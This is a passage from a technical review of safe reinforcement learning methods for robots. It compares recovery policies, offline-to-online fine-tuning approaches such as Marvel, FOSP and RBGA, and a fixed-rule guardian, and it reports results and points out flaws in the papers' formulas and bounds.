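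DEA-RRL keeps its critic and recovery policy fixed after pretraining, so they can also protect a policy that never learns online. The paper attached them to policies trained offline with implicit Q-learning, without regard to safety, and ran 500 test episodes per task. On PointGoal1, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 76% to 4%, and the reward fell from 12.7 to 9.9. On CarGoal1, the share fell from 94% to 12%. On DoggoGoal1, it fell from 84% to zero, but the recovery policy was in control for 85% of the steps and the reward halved.

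### Training recovery wholly from a log

Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL) trains everything offline. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*. A robot arm has to bring an object or its own gripper to a goal without entering a box around an obstacle. RbSL works as follows:

1. The task policy imitates logged actions, with more weight on those that led quickly to a goal. If an episode ended somewhere safe, the method may treat a place that the robot reached later in it as the intended goal, so failed attempts become useful examples.
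2. The recovery policy learns from a selection of the log. The method removes episodes that missed the goal and then those with no cost. The remaining episodes entered the forbidden box and still succeeded, so they show how to get out.
3. In these episodes, the method changes the cost of the last step inside the box from 1 to 0, so that the critic does not penalise the action that led out.
4. When the robot acts, the recovery policy takes over if the risk critic's estimate for the task policy's action is above a limit.

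To discourage unfamiliar actions, RbSL samples actions that have a high estimated chance of reaching the goal, assumes that they lead elsewhere, and trains their value towards zero. It doesn't directly check whether the log contains these actions, so it may penalise some that are logged. It also lowers only the value for reaching the goal, so an unfamiliar action whose risk is underestimated keeps its low risk estimate. CPQ, by contrast, raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.

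The researchers cannot have used two of the formulas as printed. The recovery policy minimises Qr − λ(Qc − l), which would reward it for missing the goal and for taking risks, so the policy should maximise this expression instead. The takeover rule compares the risk critic with the cost limit l, which is 1.5 in the experiments. The critic's recursion can never produce a value above 1, so recovery would never start.

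Cao and colleagues tested RbSL on four simulated tasks with five seeds each, using logs that mixed skilled and random behaviour in different proportions. Overall, RbSL reached the goal in 73% of episodes at an average cost of 1.2, better on both measures than any of the four other methods. On the pick-and-place task, the cost was 0.9 with a fully skilled log, but it exceeded the limit when the log was mostly random, reaching 2.1 at 80% random and 2.5 at 90%. Random behaviour provides plenty of violations but few examples of returning to safety, and an offline recovery policy can't explore to find more.

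### Taking over when the estimate is unreliable

More recent methods also hand over control when the critic has too little evidence. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a critic that outputs four numbers for each state and action. One gives the estimated risk. The others (ν, α and β) give the uncertainty about it:

uncertainty = β / (ν × (α − 1))

The number ν represents the amount of evidence. With α = 3 and β = 1.2, the uncertainty is 0.15 if ν = 4 and 0.6 if ν = 1. In the USB task, recovery starts when the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45, so with ν = 1 it would start even if the estimated risk were 0.1.

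The recovery policy learns offline from demonstrations in which people steered the robot away from near-failures. It is trained to choose actions with low estimated risk while staying close to the demonstrated ones, which makes it less likely to choose actions whose risk is underestimated. Training used 150 demonstrations for each simulated task and 200 for the real robot.

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a real robot arm that learned to plug in a USB connector. They trained each method in three sessions of three hours. An ordinary risk critic with the same recovery policy averaged 35 unsafe events per session, and the final policy succeeded 68% of the time. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events and succeeded 83% of the time. When only the estimated risk could trigger recovery, SEVI averaged 32 unsafe events, so most of the reduction came from the uncertainty check.

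The gains were smaller in simulation. Unsafe events fell from 220 to 154 when the robot pulled a block out of a stack, and from 358 to 310 when it carried a nut to a peg.

In a separate test, Shithil and Liu found that an ordinary risk critic becomes less accurate when the scene changes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe episodes that a critic flags and the share of safe episodes that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables in the USB task, the ordinary critic's balanced accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.58, and SEVI's fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Under these conditions, SEVI flagged only 57% of the unsafe episodes.

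*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) extends this idea by counting a learned model's unreliable predictions as failures and training a fallback policy to avoid both these and known failures. The robot can then turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar situation. SEVI's recovery policy may have to act in unfamiliar situations, where its demonstrations may be no more helpful than the critic's estimates.

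## What goes wrong when an offline policy continues to learn online?

Recovery RL learns about danger from its log but learns its task online. Offline-to-online learning instead trains a complete policy on the log and then continues training it through interaction. Training on the log should prevent most of the dangerous early mistakes, and interaction should correct any errors the policy learned from the log.

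Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024; published 2026), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found that the simplest version of this plan often fails. They trained a policy and its critics offline with CPQ, then passed them unchanged to SAC-Lag, an online method with a Lagrange multiplier. On BallCircle, with a cost budget of 20, the offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 100 online updates, with three episodes per update, the reward had fallen to 55 and the cost to zero. After 500 updates the reward was 177, only 11 more than at the start, while a policy trained online from scratch reached 242. The paper attributes the failure to two causes and proposes a method, Marvel, to address both.

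### Familiar actions look free

Most logged actions have zero cost, so the cost critic predicts almost no cost for familiar actions, while CPQ's penalty makes it predict high costs for unfamiliar ones. Online, this discourages the agent from trying new actions.

Suppose that waiting at a junction has a reward of 3 and an estimated cost of 0. Creeping forward has a reward of 6 and is harmless, but the log doesn't contain it, and the penalty has raised its estimated cost to 30. With a multiplier of 0.65, waiting scores 3 and creeping forward scores 6 − 0.65 × 30 = −13.5. Creeping forward once would start to correct the estimate, but the high estimate makes the policy unlikely to try it.

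Marvel's remedy, value pre-alignment, takes place before the agent acts online:

1. Freeze the offline policy.
2. Continue training both critics on the log with ordinary Bellman backups for that policy, without CPQ's penalty or its check on future rewards.
3. Add a small bonus to both backups where the policy's actions are more random. The bonus is larger for reward than for cost, to encourage exploration.

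This is essentially fitted Q evaluation, except that it starts from the pretrained critics. It needs no new interaction.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues ran the policy from many state-action pairs and compared the measured outcomes with the critics' estimates. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the estimates put all pairs in the right order and −1 means exactly the reverse order:

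| Critic | Starting pairs | BallCircle, before → after | CarRun, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | from the log | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost | random | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |
| Reward | from the log | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward | random | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |

A rank correlation does not measure whether the cost estimates are too high or too low overall, but this matters less online than offline because SAC-Lag adjusts its multiplier using measured costs. If the critic estimates every cost at half its true value, doubling the multiplier offsets the error in the policy update.

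The reward critic seems to have caused more of the stalling than the cost critic. On BallCircle, re-evaluating only the cost critic gave a final reward of 64, while re-evaluating only the reward critic gave 365. Re-evaluating both gave 511, and adding the randomness bonus gave 604. The reward critic's larger role is plausible because CPQ's check on future rewards lets errors in the cost estimates distort the reward estimates too.

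For the average error after K rounds of re-evaluation, Chen and colleagues prove a bound like the one that Luo and colleagues gave for fitted Q evaluation:

error ≤ √(C × e) / (1 − γ) + γᴷ × initial error

As in that bound, C reflects the mismatch between the policy and the log, and e the regression error. The average is over the frozen policy's actions, so the bound doesn't cover the other actions that the policy moves towards once fine-tuning begins. The weaker correlations for random pairs suggest that the estimates are much poorer for those actions. Chen and colleagues found the new estimates for unfamiliar actions too optimistic, which helps exploration but makes violations more likely.

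The proof also assumes that the distribution of visited pairs stays the same after one more step. This is false for the usual discounted distribution, so the error is multiplied by √γ per round instead of γ. At γ = 0.99, this correction roughly doubles the first term of the bound.

### The multiplier does not transfer

On BallCircle, offline training with BEAR-Lag produced a multiplier of about 1,500, whereas SAC-Lag needs only about 0.65. At 1,500, an extra unit of estimated cost is worthwhile only if it brings 1,500 units of reward. No policy in the BallCircle comparison earned much more than 620 in an episode, so a learner that started with this multiplier would practically ignore reward. CPQ has no multiplier to carry over into online learning.

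Starting the multiplier at zero causes the opposite problem. If an episode has a cost of 100 and the budget is 20, the usual update with Chen and colleagues' step size of 0.0001 adds 0.008 to the multiplier. At that rate, reaching 0.65 takes 82 updates, or about 245 episodes. In their experiments, starting at zero after pre-alignment caused significant violations, while starting at 0.65 kept the cost under control. But they found 0.65 by trial, which requires online experience.

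Marvel therefore sets the multiplier with an adaptive PID controller:

λ = max(0, Kp × E + I + Kd × D)

E is a smoothed average of the excess over the budget. I is a running sum of Ki times the excess, and it cannot fall below zero. D is the recent rise in smoothed cost, or zero if the cost is falling. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd determine how strongly each part affects λ.

The controller also adjusts its own gains. After each update it multiplies Kp and Ki by

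1 + 0.05 × (recent average cost − budget) / recent average cost

With a budget of 20, an average cost of 40 raises both gains by 2.5%, and an average of 16 lowers them by 1.25%. Kd grows when costs fluctuate. Each gain stays between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. With fixed gains, the measured cost swung more widely and often far exceeded the budget.

The formula makes the controller respond most weakly just when a cautious policy starts to explore. If the recent average cost is 1 or less, Kp and Ki drop to their minimum in a single update. If the cost then rises to 40, they need about 93 updates to return to their initial values.

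The published gains also don't account for Marvel's speed. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal results on BallCircle within 20 updates. With their initial gains and a constant cost of 100, λ would be only about 0.04 by then, compared with 0.16 under the usual rule. Perhaps the program changes λ several times per policy update, or measures costs on a different scale.

### Violations along the way

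Chen and colleagues recorded results after 20% of online training and at the end. The table compares Marvel with naive fine-tuning, which continues from the offline policy and critics without pre-alignment. Each entry gives reward and cost, and the budget is 20 throughout:

| Task | Offline policy | Naive, at 20% | Naive, at end | Marvel, at 20% | Marvel, at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 580 / 19.2 | 604 / 19.8 |
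| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 | 331 / 18.8 | 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 | 538 / 17.0 | 548 / 18.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17.0 | 1,696 / 180.5 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,344 / 19.2 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| BallCircle, after BEAR-Lag | 394 / 19.0 | 175 / 101.9 | 440 / 100.0 | 621 / 19.2 | 552 / 15.2 |
| CarRun, after BEAR-Lag | 270 / 17.0 | 399 / 38.1 | 205 / 50.1 | 410 / 60.0 | 511 / 19.2 |

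On HalfCheetah, the policy's cost was nine times the budget after 800 updates of naive fine-tuning, although the initial and final policies both met the budget. Evaluating only the final policy would miss this violation. If the cost stayed at that level for only 100 updates, the 300 episodes run during those updates would incur about 54,000 cost units, while the budget allows 6,000.

Marvel can also violate the constraint, because its cost can spike at the start of fine-tuning before the controller brings it down. On CarRun, the offline policy trained with BEAR-Lag met the budget, but Marvel's cost was three times the budget after 100 updates. On AntRun, Marvel hardly improved reward or cost.

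Chen and colleagues also plot the highest reward reached so far against the total cost incurred during training, and Marvel does best on this measure. The measure is more informative than a final score, but the highest reward may come from a policy that exceeded the cost budget.

Part of the improvement on BallCircle comes from a weak starting point. The Constrained Decision Transformer, trained only offline, earned a reward of 522 on BallCircle at a cost of 18.3, and 329 on CarCircle at a cost of 18.1. Marvel's final rewards were only 16% and 4% higher, and the transformer incurred no violations during training. However, the transformer exceeded the cost budget on the other four tasks in that comparison.

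### Can the learner discard its old critics?

Marvel's re-evaluation starts from the pretrained critics, despite their errors. When Chen and colleagues started it from newly initialised critics, the final BallCircle policy had a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. They suggest that the re-evaluation is too short for new critics to learn good estimates.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for tasks without a cost budget. During offline training, their method learns only to imitate the logged actions. It then trains a fresh critic on the log for 10,000 steps, which takes about 30 seconds, before online learning begins. Without this warm-up, online training could become unstable.

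They added the method to four existing algorithms and tested them on simulated robot arms that are rewarded only for completing a task. On a button puzzle, one algorithm's success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. All four also improved at arranging three cubes. On three tasks with human demonstrations, most versions did about as well as with pretrained critics.

These findings are compatible with Marvel's because the methods protect the pretrained policy differently. Li and colleagues keep the log in the replay data during online learning, and most of their algorithms keep an imitation term in the policy's objective. Both measures restrain the policy while the critic is still inaccurate. Marvel's online stage has no imitation term and learns only from new experience.

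A bad critic also does more harm when there is a cost budget, because an inaccurate cost critic can lead to collisions rather than the wasted attempts that result from an inaccurate reward critic. Li and colleagues did not measure costs, so their results don't show that a safe learner can do without a pretrained cost critic.

### Keeping the offline policy in reserve

Another approach leaves the offline policy unchanged and trains a new one beside it. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a world model, a network that predicts future images, rewards and costs. The agent can then practise partly on predicted experience, so it needs fewer real interactions.

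During fine-tuning, each of the two policies proposes an action. FOSP divides the estimated reward of each action by the largest possible total reward, subtracts the estimated cost divided by the largest possible total cost, and favours the action with the higher score. This safeguard is weak. If an episode has 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the largest discounted total cost is about 317 with FOSP's discount factor, so an action that adds 10 units of cost loses only 0.03 points. With the published settings, the agent would choose the safer of two actions that differ only by this cost 50.1% of the time. If the published temperature of 10 is really an inverse temperature, the figure would still be only 58%.

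Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five navigation tasks with camera images, using logs of 600 episodes. They report the average cost per episode at several points during fine-tuning:

| Task | Before | After 20,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| PointPush1 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
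| PointGoal2 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The cost more than doubled at first on PointGoal1 but fell on the other four tasks. When the log contained only safe episodes, the world model predicted no danger anywhere, and the policy frequently violated the constraints.

They also fine-tuned a real robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Its log held 200 episodes, 50 of them with collisions. The new tasks changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles. The table gives the share of 20 tests with a collision at each stage:

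| New task | Before fine-tuning | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but about 25 collisions occurred in tests during the process. The final policies were still far from safe. Four collisions in 20 tests are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 40%.

### Spending what remains of the budget

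FOSP's choice between policies ignores the cost already incurred in an episode. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, posted in October, address this for simulated robot hands that pass or throw objects to each other. A fixed offline policy serves as a guide, while a new policy learns online. The program subtracts each cost from the episode's budget and compares what remains with the estimated future cost of both proposed actions:

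- It takes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the remaining budget and is at most 1 unit higher than that of the online action.
- Otherwise it takes the online action, if that fits the budget.
- If neither fits, it takes the action with the lower estimated cost.

Suppose the agent has used 22 of 30 units of allowed cost. If the estimated cost is 7 for the guide's action and 6.5 for the online policy's action, the guide acts. If the online policy's estimate is 5 instead, the online policy acts. The guide can act only in the first part of each episode, and this part shrinks until the online policy chooses every action after 40,000 of the 100,000 training iterations.

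Yu and colleagues limit the combined policy's excess over the budget to the online policy's own excess, plus

(1 + 2ε) × the expected number of steps on which the guide may act

where ε is the largest error in the cost estimates. For their 75-step episodes, the expected number of steps is initially 37.5. Even with perfect estimates, the combined policy could therefore exceed a budget of 30 by 37.5 units more than the online policy does. The online policy's own excess may be large too, because it starts untrained.

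The budget check also begins late. RBGA first collects 500,000 transitions, then collects about 819,000 more while training its cost estimator for 2,000 iterations. At 75 steps per episode, about 17,600 episodes pass before the first check. This delay is acceptable in a simulator, but it would be a serious objection to using RBGA on a real hand.

On all four main tasks, RBGA ended with higher rewards than six alternatives while keeping its cost near the budget. The comparison used three seeds and didn't include Marvel or FOSP. Without the budget check, the policy took longer to meet the budget, which supports the central idea. Yu and colleagues ran a trained policy on a real robot arm and hand, but the policy learned only in simulation.

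### A guardian with a fixed rule

In RLPD-GX, the learner pursues reward freely and a separate guardian enforces safety. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, give the guardian a predefined rule that classifies every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The guardian replaces any forbidden action the learner proposes with the nearest permitted one. The value backups also use only permitted actions. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) published the method in July as *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*.

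The guardian works from the first online step and doesn't depend on a cost critic. Every executed action obeys the rule, as long as each state has a permitted action. The theorem proves that repeated backups converge to a single set of values, not that the rule prevents harm.

In experiments on Atari video games, the agent's median time to its first violation on Seaquest was 9,634 steps, more than twice the 4,156 steps for the best alternative, but violations still occurred.

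Unlike Recovery RL, RLPD-GX stores the action the guardian substituted rather than the one the learner proposed, so the critic gets no online evidence about forbidden actions. As with Recovery RL, removing the safeguard after training could be dangerous.

The rule must also forbid actions early enough to prevent a violation. For the braking car, a rule that only forbids driving into the lorry would permit full speed until a crash was unavoidable.
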